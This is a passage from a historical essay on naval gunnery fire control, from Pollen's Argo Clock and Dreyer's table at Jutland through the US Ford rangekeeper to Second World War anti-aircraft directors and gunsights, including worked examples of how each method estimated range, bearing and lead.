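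Naval Gazing reports that a Dreyer Table operated by an experienced gunnery officer could usually match Pollen's results in tests. The officers also distrusted complex machinery and thought people would prove more reliable. The test results were a good reason not to pay much more for the Argo Clock, but they did not test Pollen's main argument, that operators would make mistakes under fire, because the trials used skilled men in peacetime. A fair test would have needed ordinary crews, bad visibility and a target that changed course, preferably with some operators missing.

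The navy's tactics made the cheaper machine easier to defend. In his orders of August 1914, quoted in *The Long range Battle and Shell debate*, John Jellicoe called action on a parallel course "one of the underlying objects of my tactics". Shortly before Jutland he was still telling his squadrons to form a single line as long as the two fleets were on similar courses. In such a battle the range rate would stay fairly low, and Dreyer's method would lose little by relying on the eye.

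The historian Jon Sumida has proposed that from about 1912 the navy had a more specific plan to close to around 10,000 yards, fire intensely for five minutes and turn away before the enemy's torpedoes arrived. A 30-knot torpedo needs about ten minutes to run that far. Another historian, Matthew Seligmann, calls the evidence for such a plan "at the very least questionable". The case for Dreyer's table does not depend on Sumida's proposal, because Jellicoe expressed his preference for parallel courses in his written orders.

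### Self-interest or good judgment?

Sumida made the most influential case against the Admiralty in a book published in 1989. In his reading, the Navy rejected the better machine partly because it threatened the men judging it. Gunnery officers owed their high standing to the skill that long-range shooting required, and Pollen offered to make much of that skill unnecessary. Scott's director had moved judgment from gunlayers to officers, but the Argo Clock would have taken it from the officers too.

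Dreyer's own position adds weight to the charge. He was an assistant to the Director of Naval Ordnance, whose department dealt with the fleet's guns, and took part in trials of Pollen's equipment in 1907. He later had a large say in the choice between the two systems and consistently favoured his own. Epstein goes further and argues that the Royal Navy pirated the invention and that the US Navy later did the same. Oh (2025), reviewing Epstein's book, describes the British part as a mixture of dishonesty and an inflated sense of institutional entitlement. In the 1920s a royal commission found some features of Dreyer's Mark III table similar to Pollen's work and awarded Pollen £30,000.

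The finding helps Pollen's reputation as an inventor more than it helps the argument that his machine would have changed the battle, because if the navy copied his best ideas into the Dreyer Table, ships with that table already had some of the benefit.

Brooks, an engineer and historian, defends the Admiralty in *Dreadnought Gunnery and the Battle of Jutland*. He drew on official records that Sumida had used little. Sumida had relied heavily on Pollen's papers and had the support of Pollen's family. According to the publisher's summary of Brooks's book, the Dreyer Tables were better suited to battle conditions, and British battlecruiser losses at Jutland came mainly from poor tactics and training. On this view, the Admiralty compared two systems against the battle it expected to fight and chose reasonably. Sumida (2005) replied in *Gunnery, Procurement, and Strategy in the Dreadnought Era*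 that Brooks was attacking a consensus that did not exist and that his book had serious analytical shortcomings.

Brooks makes the stronger argument about motive. Officers who only wanted to protect their craft from machinery would hardly have bought so many of Pollen's rangefinder mounts, or kept adding automatic features to Dreyer's table. Cost, untested promises and dependence on one supplier were reasonable grounds for caution. But Sumida's suspicion of the process is fair, because Dreyer had a rival design and should not have had so much influence over the decision. The Argo Clock was better at following a changing rate, while Dreyer's plots were better at getting a usable estimate from poor measurements.

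### What Jutland can and cannot settle

At Jutland less than 3 per cent of the British fleet's heavy shells hit. The worst shooting came in the opening action, the Run to the South, in which Vice Admiral David Beatty's six battlecruisers fought five German ones. Brooks counts at most eleven hits by the British battlecruisers and at least 34 by the German ones. Beatty lost the *Indefatigable* and the *Queen Mary*. Thin armour, exposed propellant charges and effective German shells help to explain why the German hits did so much damage, but not why the British scored so few.

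Several historians whom Brooks quotes blame the choice of fire control equipment. Comparing ships with different clocks is one way to check this. *Range Finding and Course Plotting* gives a ship-by-ship list, which it credits to Sumida, and the entries add up as follows.

| Clock in use at Jutland | Battleships | Battlecruisers |
|---|---|---|
| Vickers (fixed rate) | 11 | 5 |
| Dreyer and Elphinstone | 13 | 2 |
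| Argo | 4 | 2 |

Dreyer worked with the engineer Keith Elphinstone, and *Range Finding and Course Plotting* describes their clock as a copy made from Pollen's plans.

The figure of six Argo clocks is uncertain, since some accounts mention only one ship with a Pollen system. This may be partly because they count different things. In the list, only the *Orion* had both Pollen's clock and his plotting table, while the other five ships had an Argo clock combined with a Dreyer Table. The entry for the battlecruiser *Princess Royal* is also doubtful, because a note to it refers to her captain's report on her "Argo tower", which might have held only Pollen's rangefinder mount. The page that prints the list also contains mistakes. For example, it gives the *Orion* 15-inch guns, although *Orion Class Dreadnought Battleship* correctly lists them as 13.5-inch.

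The claims about how well these ships shot are no more certain. One of the historians Brooks disputes says that the *Queen Mary* shot best in Beatty's force, and credits her Argo clock. This may be true, but the six ships scored at most eleven hits between them, so the best ship may have led by only one or two. If the list is right, two of the six had Argo clocks, and the squadron's total was still very poor.

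Single battleships of the main fleet, which fought later in the day, provide just as little evidence. *MONARCH* records that the ship of that name, which had a Dreyer Table, fired only two salvoes at the German battleship *König* and scored a hit. Her sister ship the *Orion*, with the Argo clock, fired 51 heavy shells. If each shell independently had a 3 per cent chance of hitting, a ship firing 51 shells would score one or two hits on average. By luck alone she would score none about one time in five, and three or more about one time in five. Even if a clock doubled a ship's accuracy, figures this small could easily fail to show it.

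According to Naval Gazing, the British battleships shot very well in the main fleet action, and the battlecruisers had suffered from poor visibility. Yet 24 of the 28 battleships in the list had no Argo clock. Dreyer commanded the fleet flagship, the *Iron Duke*, and received an honour for her conduct and shooting. If similar equipment gave good results in one part of the fleet and bad results in another, much of the difference must have come from something else. This fits Brooks's emphasis on training, although the two forces also fought at different times and in different light.

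The German equipment supports the same conclusion. The battlecruiser *Derfflinger* had seven rangefinders, and her crew sent their readings to a device that averaged them. She also had an instrument similar to the dumaresq and a clock for keeping the range. Naval Gazing rates the German system as a whole as probably worse than the British one on technical merit, especially at long range, yet the Germans won the gunnery duel in the Run to the South.

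The Germans seem to have been quicker at finding the initial range. *Range Finding and Course Plotting* reports that the German Zeiss rangefinders worked better on a hazy target without sharp edges, although their operators were said to tire sooner. Most British dreadnoughts still had nine-foot rangefinders, while a more accurate fifteen-foot model was only gradually reaching the fleet. German ships also fired their opening salvoes in a "ladder", sending off several at ranges about 400 yards apart without waiting for the first to land, then using the splashes to narrow down the range. The British adopted a version of this after the battle. Neither an Argo Clock nor a Dreyer Table could have made up for a bad first range.

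Pollen's machine might still have been useful. It would have helped most when the range rate was high and changing or when the target kept disappearing into haze, and both could easily happen in a battlecruiser action. An Admiralty investigation after Jutland privately criticised the Dreyer Table as inadequate. Jutland is poor evidence either that the Argo Clock would have reversed the result or that the Admiralty had picked the better machine.

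Later designers sided with Pollen on the main point. Naval Gazing calls Dreyer's approach a dead end and notes that by the start of the Second World War nearly all navies used machines that generated range and bearing together. The Royal Navy replaced the Dreyer Table in ships built after 1927 with a system that Epstein regards as the navy's second piracy of Pollen and Isherwood's work. By then gyroscopes and electrical transmission had improved greatly, so the success of these machines does not prove that the Argo Clock was ready for the whole fleet in 1912. Dreyer's tables stayed in many older ships, and the navy retired the last one in 1965.

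## The American case for keeping an expert at the machine

The US Navy took an approach somewhere between Pollen's and Dreyer's. The Ford Rangekeeper Mark I, which first went to sea in 1916, generated a changing range and bearing as continuously as the Argo Clock did. But the results depended on an estimate of the enemy's course and speed, and the machine's dials showed how well this estimate agreed with what observers could see. The operator, usually an officer, was responsible for correcting the estimate.

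The navy wanted such a machine because its gunnery officers were struggling to keep up. Weapons and Warfare describes target practices in which they had to combine rangefinder readings, plotted rates and spotters' corrections faster than they could manage. Some ships could reach the time limit without scoring a hit. They were firing at 10,000 to 12,000 yards, while reports from Europe described ships opening fire at 20,000. In 1916 a board of officers warned that the standard plotting board, which found the range rate from a line of past ranges, would lag too far behind in a fast action with frequent turns. Jutland was such an action. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Some Mutual Relations of Gunnery and Tactics* explains that both sides manoeuvred constantly to avoid torpedoes.

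The inventor was Hannibal Ford. Clymer's *The Mechanical Analog Computers of Hannibal Ford and William Newell* traces his career from typewriter mechanisms and a speed control for the New York subways to Sperry Gyroscope, where he became chief engineer. In 1915 he started his own company. The navy asked both him and Sperry for a machine to keep the range, and bought one from each to encourage competition. In May 1916 a naval inspector found Ford's machine "entirely successful" and thought Sperry's needed more work.

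### How the rangekeeper worked

The operator began by entering what he knew about the two ships. A gyrocompass supplied his own ship's course, and he could enter its speed by hand. An instrument high on the mast gave the target's bearing. *Rangekeeper Mark I, Mod. 3*, a chapter from a navy course for officers, treats these three figures as accurate but warns that the other inputs could be badly wrong. The range came from rangefinders or an estimate, and somebody had to guess the enemy's course and speed.

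For each ship, a mechanism known as a component solver split the speed into parts along and across the line of sight. Gears combined these into the range rate, dR, and the sideways rate, RdB. An integrator then added up the range rate as time passed:

present range = starting range + accumulated change in range

For the bearing, the machine first divided the sideways rate by the range:

dB = RdB ÷ R

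A second integrator added up the result to give a generated bearing. As the line of sight turned, the component solvers split the same two speeds into different components, so the range rate changed without anyone resetting it.

Ford's main mechanical improvement was to the integrators. In Pollen's version, only gravity pressed a ball against the turning disc, and the ball could slip. Ford stacked two balls between the disc and a cylinder and held them tight with stiff springs, so his integrator could drive the connected parts without losing accuracy.

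The guns needed the range at the moment the shells would land, which the navy called the advance range:

advance range = present range + dR × (time of flight + transmission interval) + corrections

The transmission interval was the short delay between reading the range and firing. If the range was falling by 500 yards a minute, and this delay plus the shell's time of flight came to thirty seconds, the guns needed a setting 250 yards below the present range.

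Ford kept the machine simple by treating the time of flight as proportional to the range, which is only roughly true. He also left out the wind. The crew had to work out a wind correction separately and enter it by hand. They based it on the apparent wind, which combines the true wind with the wind caused by the ship's own movement and so changes when the ship turns. The rangekeeper gave a captain more freedom to manoeuvre, but his gunnery officer still had to recalculate the wind correction after each turn.

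### Correcting the guess

The front of the machine had a dial with a small outline of the target. The outline turned to show the target's estimated course, and a button moved along it to show its estimated speed. Two wires crossed the dial. When the observed and generated bearings disagreed, the vertical wire moved off the button in the direction the operator needed to move the button. The horizontal wire did the same for range. For example, if the operator kept having to crank in longer ranges, the wire moved up, which meant the estimated range rate was too low.

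The horizontal wire relied on an integrator run in reverse to turn a changing range back into a rate. But according to *Rangekeeper Mark I, Mod. 3*, operators seldom used the wire. They preferred a plotter that Ford's company added to the machine, which worked much like the range plot on Dreyer's table. A pencil drew the generated range, while a man connected by telephone to the rangefinders marked their readings on the same paper and drew an average line through them. If the two lines were not parallel, the estimate of the enemy's course or speed was wrong.

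To see how the correction worked, suppose the firing ship is steaming north at 20 knots, with an enemy ship 15,000 yards due east. The enemy is steaming at 25 knots on a course about 37 degrees west of north, which carries her towards the firing ship at 15 knots and northward at 20 knots. The operator has guessed a speed of 20 knots and a course 30 degrees west of north, which gives only 10 knots towards the firing ship and 17.3 knots northward.

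| Minutes | Estimate in use | Generated range (yards) | Observed range (yards) | Generated bearing | Observed bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 knots, 30° west of north | 15,000 | 15,000 | 90.0° | 90.0° |
| 3 | 20 knots, 30° | 13,989 | 13,480 | 91.1° | 90.0° |
| 4 | 25 knots, 30° | 13,058 | 12,973 | 89.8° | 90.0° |
| 5 | 25 knots, 37° | 12,465 | 12,466 | 90.0° | 90.0° |

After three minutes the generated range is about 510 yards too long and the generated bearing is about a degree too far right. The operator resets both to the observed values and raises the enemy speed setting to 25 knots. A minute later the bearing has drifted slightly to the left and the range is still 85 yards too long. He resets them again and sets the enemy's course seven degrees further towards him, and the generated and observed values then agree.

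He needs the bearing as well as the range because many different guesses produce the same range rate. An enemy coming straight at him at 15 knots would close as fast as this one, and so would one making 30 knots on a course 30 degrees west of north. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Main Battery Systems* points out that only one combination of course and speed matches both rates. It also gives a guide to which one to change. If the target is moving mainly across the line of sight, as here, changing the speed affects the bearing more than the range, and changing the course affects the range more than the bearing. If she is moving mainly along the line, the effects are reversed.

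The example is unrealistic in assuming that the observed ranges are perfect. With the optical rangefinders of 1916, errors in the readings would have hidden a gap of 85 yards after one minute. The operator would have had to wait for a larger gap or give more weight to the bearing. *Rangekeeper Mark I, Mod. 3* states that in practice he depended largely on the spotter's estimate of the target's course. The machine was very good for testing that estimate, but somebody aloft still had to make a reasonable one.

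If the enemy turned, the observed and generated figures would begin to differ. Suppose the enemy ship turns due north at the end of the fifth minute, still at 25 knots. A minute later, the observed range is about the same, but the generated range has fallen by another 508 yards. The observed bearing has moved 0.8 degrees to the left, while the generated bearing has stayed still. A faulty rangefinder could explain the first difference but not the second, so the operator has good reason to conclude that the enemy has turned. The guns will fire short until he corrects the machine's settings. He can keep the old speed as his starting guess and change only the course.

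### The trial in the *Texas*

The first rangekeeper went aboard the battleship *Texas* on 19 July 1916, according to *USN Fire Control Equipment*. Hannibal Ford installed and tested it himself. In early August a board of gunnery lieutenants tried it out and wrote a favourable report.

The board's main test problem was the familiar example of two ships passing in opposite directions at 30 knots, taken from Ford's own proposal of the year before. The board reported that none of the navy's existing methods could handle it. The problem suited the machine very well, though no American battleship of the time could reach 30 knots.

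It was also a test of arithmetic. The officers had made up both ships' courses and speeds, so nobody had to estimate anything or decide whether a rangefinder was wrong. The result showed that the machine could calculate correctly from good inputs, but it gave little idea of how an operator would do with poor ones.

The board reported that the rangekeeper's value "depends considerably upon the expertness of the operator" and his skill in using the data. It asked for six or eight machines as soon as possible, and wanted ships to use them continuously alongside the old plotting methods.

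The officers who reached this conclusion were the kind who would run the machine, so a device that made their skill more valuable was bound to appeal to them more than one that replaced it. Their enthusiasm should be treated with care for that reason, but their finding about expertise follows from the design, since two of the most important inputs were guesses.

### The comparison in the *Louisiana*

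In 1918 the navy tried the Ford and Pollen machines side by side in the battleship *Louisiana*, and her captain reported on them in March 1919. He found them equally accurate. The Ford was smaller and lighter, but harder to maintain and much harder to use. He wrote that "any good man" could run the Pollen without an officer present, but that nobody should "touch the Ford excepting in the presence of an officer". His crew had considerably more confidence in the Pollen.

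The captain added that his men had not worked the Ford enough to feel fully qualified to compare the two. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some of their difficulty, and a single ship is a small sample. But his finding on accuracy has some support. A British fire control expert who visited America in 1917 thought the Ford had about the same merits and faults as Pollen's clock, and Clymer, who had worked as an engineer for Ford's company, calls the two machines "about a standoff".

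The *Louisiana* report also supports the *Texas* board's view that the Ford needed an expert. The lieutenants in the *Texas* seem to have been content with that, while the captain of the *Louisiana* counted it as a drawback.

### What the expert was for

The best argument for the Ford design is that once a machine could keep up with a changing range rate, calculation was no longer the main source of error. The largest remaining errors came from the estimates and the rangefinders, and an automatic machine could not identify which was at fault. A person could, by comparing range with bearing, asking the spotter what he saw, or ignoring a reading that made no sense. Ford's company made this argument, which is the strong-link view applied to one job, when it explained that the attendant could "exercise a certain amount of discretion in acceptance of incoming information".

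The rangekeeper also let the operator use his judgment earlier, because he could compare generated and observed figures before the guns fired. Weapons and Warfare seems to claim too much when it argues that spotting had until then been the only real check on the calculation, so that officers had to fire before they could learn it was wrong. Dreyer's table and the older American plots already let officers compare ranges before firing. Ford added the ability to check course, speed, range and bearing together on one machine.

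Reliability was another reason to keep an operator. The machine was almost entirely mechanical. Its only electrical input came from the gyrocompass, and the operator could enter that by hand if it failed. The prototype had also taken the target's bearing automatically, but on the production model a man matched a pointer by hand. Weapons and Warfare explains this as a way to let him check the figure. In 1917 an officer of the Bureau of Ordnance gave a simpler reason, to make the machine "entirely independent of all other apparatus". The two reasons are connected, because the shock of a salvo often knocked the Sperry bearing transmitters out of step, and a man turning a handle had at least a chance of noticing when the reading jumped.

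The navy intended to put four to six rangekeepers in each battleship. If each needed an officer beside it, a ship with casualties could run out of qualified people before it ran out of working machines. Pollen's clock would have been easier to keep going. Later navy manuals tried to reduce the problem by explaining the machines thoroughly. *Rangekeeper Mark I, Mod. 3* says the machines "are not too complicated for the average person to master". *OP1064 Part 3*, the manual for a later computer, says that an operator who understands what happens inside the instrument will trust it and will not avoid its more complicated settings.

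Understanding the machine was still not enough to run it well. The later textbook warns that no firm rule exists for how much to change the machine's settings for the target's course and speed, and that only long hours of tracking real targets make an efficient operator.

### Other reasons the Ford succeeded

The navy chose the Ford before the *Louisiana* comparison, so the comparison cannot explain the choice. Ford's company quoted a price for the first nine machines in September 1916, and installation in the main battleships began in July 1917. By early 1918 every American dreadnought had at least one. A machine delivered to the *Texas* in June 1919, three months after the *Louisiana* report, had serial number 54.

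Domestic supply probably mattered a good deal. The Admiralty had worried about depending on Pollen, and the Americans had the same worry about Sperry, which had a US monopoly on gyrocompasses, so they helped create a supplier they could control. Ford's company built its fire control machines only for the navy, and a naval inspector had space in its factory. A British observer called it the "secret Fire Control Design Section" of the US Navy. The navy still ended up relying on one firm for its rangekeepers, though it was less dependent on the firm than the firm was on it.

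The rangekeeper's technology was not entirely American. In 1918 Ford's company feared that the machine infringed Pollen's patents, and Franklin Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, promised to protect the company against any lawsuit. Clymer writes instead that the navy obtained Pollen's patent during the war, and that the rangekeeper began dividing by the range to find the bearing only after that. If so, it is hard to see why the company needed Roosevelt's promise. It is also hard to see how the machine solved the *Texas* problem in 1916, unless the officers worked out the bearings of their imaginary target and cranked them in.

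Secrecy strengthened the case for a supplier of this kind. The head of the Bureau of Ordnance ordered Ford's company to tell nobody that it was making rangekeepers, and not to sell similar instruments to other governments. The company stayed so obscure that Franklyn Kirk had never heard of it before he joined in 1937, as he recalls in *Flow Schematic*. Sperry advertised its products, sold equipment abroad and showed Japanese officers round its plant. It lost favour partly because of this openness, but also because its equipment kept going wrong.

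Price is a weaker explanation for the Ford's success. The first nine machines cost $100,000, or about $11,000 each, and later ones cost $8,000. At the later price, the four to six machines on a ship cost $32,000 to $48,000. Without a quotation from Pollen for a similar order, nobody can say that the Ford won because it was cheaper. In 1917 the company also brought out a Mark II for $800, which the navy ordered for its battleships, cruisers, destroyers and gunboats. The Mark II did the arithmetic but left out the prediction and the comparison with observations, so the smaller ships lacked the feature that made an expert useful.

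That leaves the officers' professional interest, which may have helped in the *Texas* but did not make the machine popular. Clymer reports that some senior officers preferred the old plotting boards, on which they could "see" the situation at a glance. Weapons and Warfare also describes a cool reception in the fleet, where gunnery exercises were often too simple to need a rangekeeper. The Bureau of Ordnance replied that it had designed the machine for battle, with poor visibility and frequent changes of course, and that target practice could not reproduce these conditions. This was reasonable, and the Admiralty could have made the same argument in favour of Pollen. It also meant that the fleet had to take the machine's main advantage on trust until its exercises became harder.

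Of these explanations, control over the supplier fits the evidence best. It explains why the navy helped Ford early on and why it continued to prefer a machine that was no more accurate than Pollen's. Convenience may also partly explain the operator's role, since a company founded in 1915 could build a machine that relied on an expert sooner than one that did not.

### The Mark 8

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, all but five American battleships still used the Mark I. Its successor, the Mark 8, had entered service in the early 1930s and became the standard machine for newer battleships and cruisers. It consisted of five boxes bolted into a single console and received most of its information automatically.

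| Input | Mark I | Mark 8 | Backup in the Mark 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ship's course | Gyrocompass | Gyrocompass | By hand |
| Own ship's speed | By hand or from a propeller counter | Automatic, from a speed log | By hand |
| Target's bearing | By hand in the production model | Automatic, from the director | By hand |
| Range | By hand, from telephoned readings | Automatic in later versions, from rangefinder or radar | By hand |
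| Tilt of the deck | None | Automatic, from a gyroscope | By hand |
| Wind | Separate calculation, entered as a correction | By hand, with the machine working out its effect | None needed |
| Target's course and speed | Estimate, by hand | Estimate, by hand | None needed |

The last row matters most. In twenty years the navy had automated nearly everything an instrument could measure, but a man still set the enemy's course and speed and corrected them by comparison. Only a later anti-aircraft computer made that correction automatically.

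Radar made the comparison much faster. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery gives the accuracy of the cruisers' fire control radar as 15 yards plus 0.1 per cent of the range, which is 28 yards at 13,000 yards. An operator with this radar could have recognised the 85-yard gap in the example after one minute. The navy also planned to plot only the radar range instead of readings from several rangefinders. The change was sensible because radar was much more accurate, but it removed the chance to notice that one instrument disagreed with the others.

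Automation also made the comparison of bearings less independent. In the Mark 8 system, the rangekeeper could turn the director using the bearing it generated. The director trainer watched the target through his telescope or on radar and added a correction if the sight drifted off. If he stopped paying attention, the sight would follow the machine's prediction, and the "observed" bearing would agree with the generated one however wrong both were. To guard against this, the designers put a switch in the trainer's handwheel to signal that the sight was on the target, and the operator was supposed to have that signal before he changed the estimate. When smoke hid the target, the crew could use the generated bearing in place of the observed one, but they then had no check on the bearing until they saw the enemy again.

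The navy willingly removed people from other parts of the system. Motors could turn the turrets directly from the computed orders, and a gyroscope could time the firing. A man in the plotting room still had to close a key when the guns were ready, but contacts set the exact moment of firing by completing the circuit slightly before the deck reached the right angle, to allow for the time the shell took to leave the barrel. This removed the reaction time of the man at the director, who would otherwise have had to judge the roll himself.

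### Ways around damage

More automatic connections meant more cables for a shell to cut, so the navy let crews connect the parts in different ways. Around 1918 it began to use electrical transmitters whose dials, unlike those of Sperry's, lined up by themselves. A crew could therefore switch a turret from one director to another without stopping to reset the dials. Switchboards in the plotting room made the connections and also allowed a ship to fight two enemies at once, with a separate director and rangekeeper for each.

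The textbook describes the system in the heavy cruisers of the *Baltimore* and *Oregon City* classes, which had nine 8-inch guns in three turrets. These ships could aim their guns at surface targets in four ways.

| Mode | Who followed the target | What computed the gun orders | How the orders reached the turrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Director crew | Rangekeeper in the plotting room | Main switchboard |
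| Secondary | Director crew | Director, with figures from the rangekeeper or a smaller computer | Main switchboard |
| Auxiliary | Director crew | Director, with figures from a smaller computer | Auxiliary switchboard |
| Local | Turret crew | Turret's own small computer and sights | No outside connection |

The auxiliary switchboard was in a different compartment, and its cables ran well away from the main ones so that a single hit was less likely to cut both. These cruisers had only one main rangekeeper, while battleships had two, which some ships kept in separate compartments.

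Each fallback gave people more to do. The smaller computers made less accurate predictions, so their operators might have to enter more corrections by hand. In auxiliary control, someone had to telephone the gun-sight settings to the turrets. In local control, the turret crew found the target, measured the range, entered the figures and aimed through their own telescopes. The ship therefore needed the most human skill when it was damaged and had probably lost some of its officers. The textbook explains how the equipment worked, but gives no evidence of how quickly crews could switch to these fallbacks in battle.

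The telescopes in the same turrets could be useful even when nothing had failed. They moved with the guns in every mode, offset so that they should point at the target whenever the guns were correctly aimed. One belonged to a man known as the checker. Under the older form of director firing, the gunlayers had watched only their dials. In these cruisers, if smoke and spray allowed, a man in the turret could look through his telescope and see which ship his guns were about to fire at.

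## Anti-aircraft guns: automatic tracking or a better sight for the gunner

A rangekeeper operator had minutes to correct his estimate of a ship's course and speed. Crews firing at an aircraft rarely had two minutes in all, and in a surprise attack they might have only a few seconds. The US Navy tried two approaches. In the Mark 37 system, the computer corrected its own estimate and motors moved the guns. The Mark 14 gunsight calculated only how far ahead of the aircraft to aim, and the gunner aimed the gun himself. By 1945 most warships carried both, and officers disagreed about which should control the larger guns in a surprise attack.

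### Why aircraft were harder to hit

The United States Fleet's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* (1945), a report from the navy's wartime high command, gives 10,000, 3,500 and 1,500 yards as the distances at which 5-inch, 40 mm and 20 mm guns were expected to begin firing. An aircraft flying at 200 knots, or about 112 yards a second, would cover those distances in 89, 31 and 13 seconds. For the Baka, a piloted rocket bomb that Japan introduced in 1945, the report puts the times at 53, 13 and 5.5 seconds. In the five minutes that the rangekeeper operator needed in the earlier example, the 200-knot aircraft would have flown nearly 17 nautical miles.

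Aircraft also climb and dive, so the crew had to measure an aircraft's angle above the horizon and estimate how fast it was gaining or losing height, in addition to everything they needed to know about a target ship.

Few shells hit an aircraft directly, so the larger guns fired shells with a time fuze, which burst after a set number of seconds. The crew therefore had to get the flight time right to set the fuze. Gunnery instructions for aircraft carriers (Air Force, Pacific Fleet, 1944) give fuze settings of two seconds for 1,600 yards and three seconds for 2,300. A shell therefore travelled about 700 yards in the third second, and an error of a tenth of a second moved the burst by about 70 yards.

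Spotting helped much less against aircraft than it had against ships. The target had moved on by the time a spotter had judged the bursts, and when several ships fired at once he could rarely tell which bursts were his own ship's.

### The Mark 37 system

The Mark 37 director was a rotating steel housing high in the ship, with six or seven men inside. Its computer was in a plotting room below. *Linear-Rate Antiaircraft Fire Control Systems*, a chapter of the navy's textbook, describes a late version that used the Mark 1A computer instead of the wartime Mark 1. Destroyers had one complete system, cruisers and carriers had two, and battleships had four.

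An engagement began when the control officer chose an aircraft. The trainer turned the whole director towards it while the pointer raised or lowered the line of sight, each looking through a telescope. A third man found the range by radar, or a fourth found it with an optical rangefinder. A gyroscope in the plotting room measured the tilt of the deck.

The computer worked much like the rangekeeper, but it also accounted for height. As in the Mark 8 system, its predictions drove the director. Motors kept the telescopes and radar moving with the aircraft, and the pointer and trainer turned their handwheels only to correct drift.

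They also pressed keys to signal that they were on target. With automatic rate control switched on, the computer used their corrections to revise its figures for the aircraft's heading, speed and rate of climb. A man at the Mark 8 rangekeeper still did this work by hand. The control officer could telephone his own estimates to the plotting room, but in this mode he did not need to.

Finally, the computer sent out the gun orders and fuze settings. Power drives turned and raised the guns without a crewman matching dials, and other motors set the fuzes. If the drives failed, the gun crews could go back to follow-the-pointer. As a fallback for the director, the trainer could turn its housing by muscle alone, a method the textbook calls "slow and arduous".

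When engineers first connected the whole system, it oscillated. The director's movements changed the computer's estimate, and the estimate moved the director. A loop like this can swing back and forth if its corrections arrive late. Suppose a sight is one degree off, and a mechanism removes the full error at every step but works from a reading one step old. The error then runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and never settles. The complete system can therefore fail even when every part passes its own tests. If the mechanism removes only half the error each time, the swings die away. This is the usual cure, but the weaker first corrections make the system slower to follow a target that swerves.

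Radar replaced only part of the crew's work. Air Force, Pacific Fleet preferred radar for measuring range, but it told crews to use their telescopes to keep the director pointed at an aircraft whenever they could see it, because following by radar alone was harder and less accurate. At close range, radar also gave poor elevation readings for aircraft flying low over the water.

### Where the automatic system struggled

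The computer predicted where an aircraft would be by assuming that it would keep flying as it was. United States Fleet's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (April 1945) reports that the system's errors in action averaged 10 mils beyond 6,000 yards, 16 mils at 4,000 and 20 mils at 2,000. A mil is the angle that spans one yard at 1,000 yards. The summary attributes the increase to aircraft taking evasive action. The errors equal about 60 yards at 6,000 yards, 64 at 4,000 and 40 at 2,000, so the shells did not miss by a greater distance as the aircraft came closer. But the crew should have done much better at 2,000 yards, where the shells took under three seconds to arrive.

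Training had hidden the weakness because crews mostly practised on a cloth sleeve towed behind an aeroplane, which flew steadily, as the computer assumed a target would. The Admiralty's trials of Dreyer's table had the same flaw.

The navy already had simpler methods for the Mark 37. By April 1944 the command Air Force, Pacific Fleet, was advising carriers to use full automatic tracking when possible, but warned that fast or multiple targets would generally require cruder methods. In one of these, barrage fire, the crew set the fuzes to a fixed time of two or three seconds and let the aircraft fly into the bursts.

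Captains' reports show what happened when crews persisted with the full method. *Comments and Recommendations*, a chapter of the April summary, quotes the captain of the cruiser *Montpelier*, who thought it had been a mistake to try to set up a solution on an aircraft doing aerobatics. In the destroyer *Abner Read*, the director was following one aircraft when another dived on the ship. The main guns changed targets very late, and the second aircraft hit and sank her. One director aimed all the guns connected to it, as in Scott's system, and here it was following the wrong target.

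### How the Mark 14 gunsight worked

To hit a crossing aircraft, a gunner must aim ahead of it. The Mark 14 found how far ahead from two quantities:

lead angle = turning rate of the line of sight × flight time of the shell

Take an aircraft crossing at 200 knots, 1,000 yards away, with a flight time of 1.5 seconds. It moves 112.5 yards a second, so the line of sight turns at

112.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1125 radians a second, or about 6.4 degrees a second

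and the lead is

0.1125 × 1.5 = 0.169 radians, or about 9.7 degrees

The exact geometry gives 9.6 degrees, a difference of less than two yards at that range. The sight did not need the aircraft's course, speed or rate of climb, because together they affect the lead mainly through how fast the line of sight turns, which a gyroscope can measure directly.

The United States Fleet's bulletin for gunners, *Gun Sight, Mark 14*, explains how the sight worked. The gunner looked through a window at a pattern of light reflected from two small mirrors. As he swung the gun to follow an aircraft, two air-driven gyroscopes, one for sideways movement and one for elevation, tilted and moved the mirrors so that the pattern lagged behind the barrel. To keep the pattern on the aircraft, he had to push the gun further ahead. When he was following smoothly, the barrel led the aircraft by the right amount, and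 the sight had also corrected for the shell's drop.

He still had to move the gun himself, and the sight now required him to move it smoothly. If he jerked the gun, the gyroscopes registered the jerk as target movement, and the lead was wrong until he had tracked smoothly again. He had to track steadily for a second or two before firing, then keep it up through shaking, noise and smoke. According to the bulletin, if the smoke became too thick, he should lean his head to one side and aim by watching his tracers, the shells that leave a visible trail.

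### The effect of a wrong range

The sight could not measure the distance to the target, so it could not calculate the flight time on its own. A second man, the range setter, estimated the range and entered it by turning a knob. The sight thus replaced a guess about lead with a guess about range, although the Sperry company claimed in the bulletin it wrote for the navy that the sight "takes the guesswork out of the picture".

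The knob clicked every 400 yards. In the example, the true range of 1,000 yards falls between two clicks. If the flight time is roughly proportional to range, the nearest settings give these results:

| Range set (yards) | Flight time assumed (seconds) | Lead (degrees) | Where the shells pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 34 yards behind |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 9.7 | On the target |
| 1,200 | 1.8 | 11.6 | 34 yards ahead |
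| 1,600 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 101 yards ahead |

A Japanese fighter was about ten yards long, so an error of one half-click was enough to miss it completely.

The same error did little harm when an aircraft flew almost straight at the gun. Suppose the aircraft is 1,000 yards away and heading for a point on the deck 50 yards from the gunner. The line of sight turns at only about a third of a degree a second, the lead is half a degree, and setting the range to 1,200 yards by mistake moves the shells by less than two yards. The bulletin therefore told 20 mm crews to set 800 or 1,200 yards for incoming aircraft and leave the knob alone. The sight worked best when the gunner was defending his own ship and worst when he was defending the ship next to it, because aircraft attacking that ship crossed his view.

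Against incoming aircraft, crews of the longer-ranged 40 mm guns were to set the range too short on purpose. With an aircraft at 3,000 yards, the range setter chose 2,400 and the guns opened fire at once. The tracers passed below and behind the aircraft, then climbed through it as it came in. Once they were clearly above it, he dropped the setting to 1,600 yards and they climbed through it again. Air Force, Pacific Fleet recommended much the same procedure, but doubted that anyone could see exactly when the tracers were passing through the aircraft. It explained that the navy had developed the Mark 14 because people judge depth poorly except at very short range. The range setter still relied on that poor judgment, though he only had to notice a large miss.

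### The Mark 51 director

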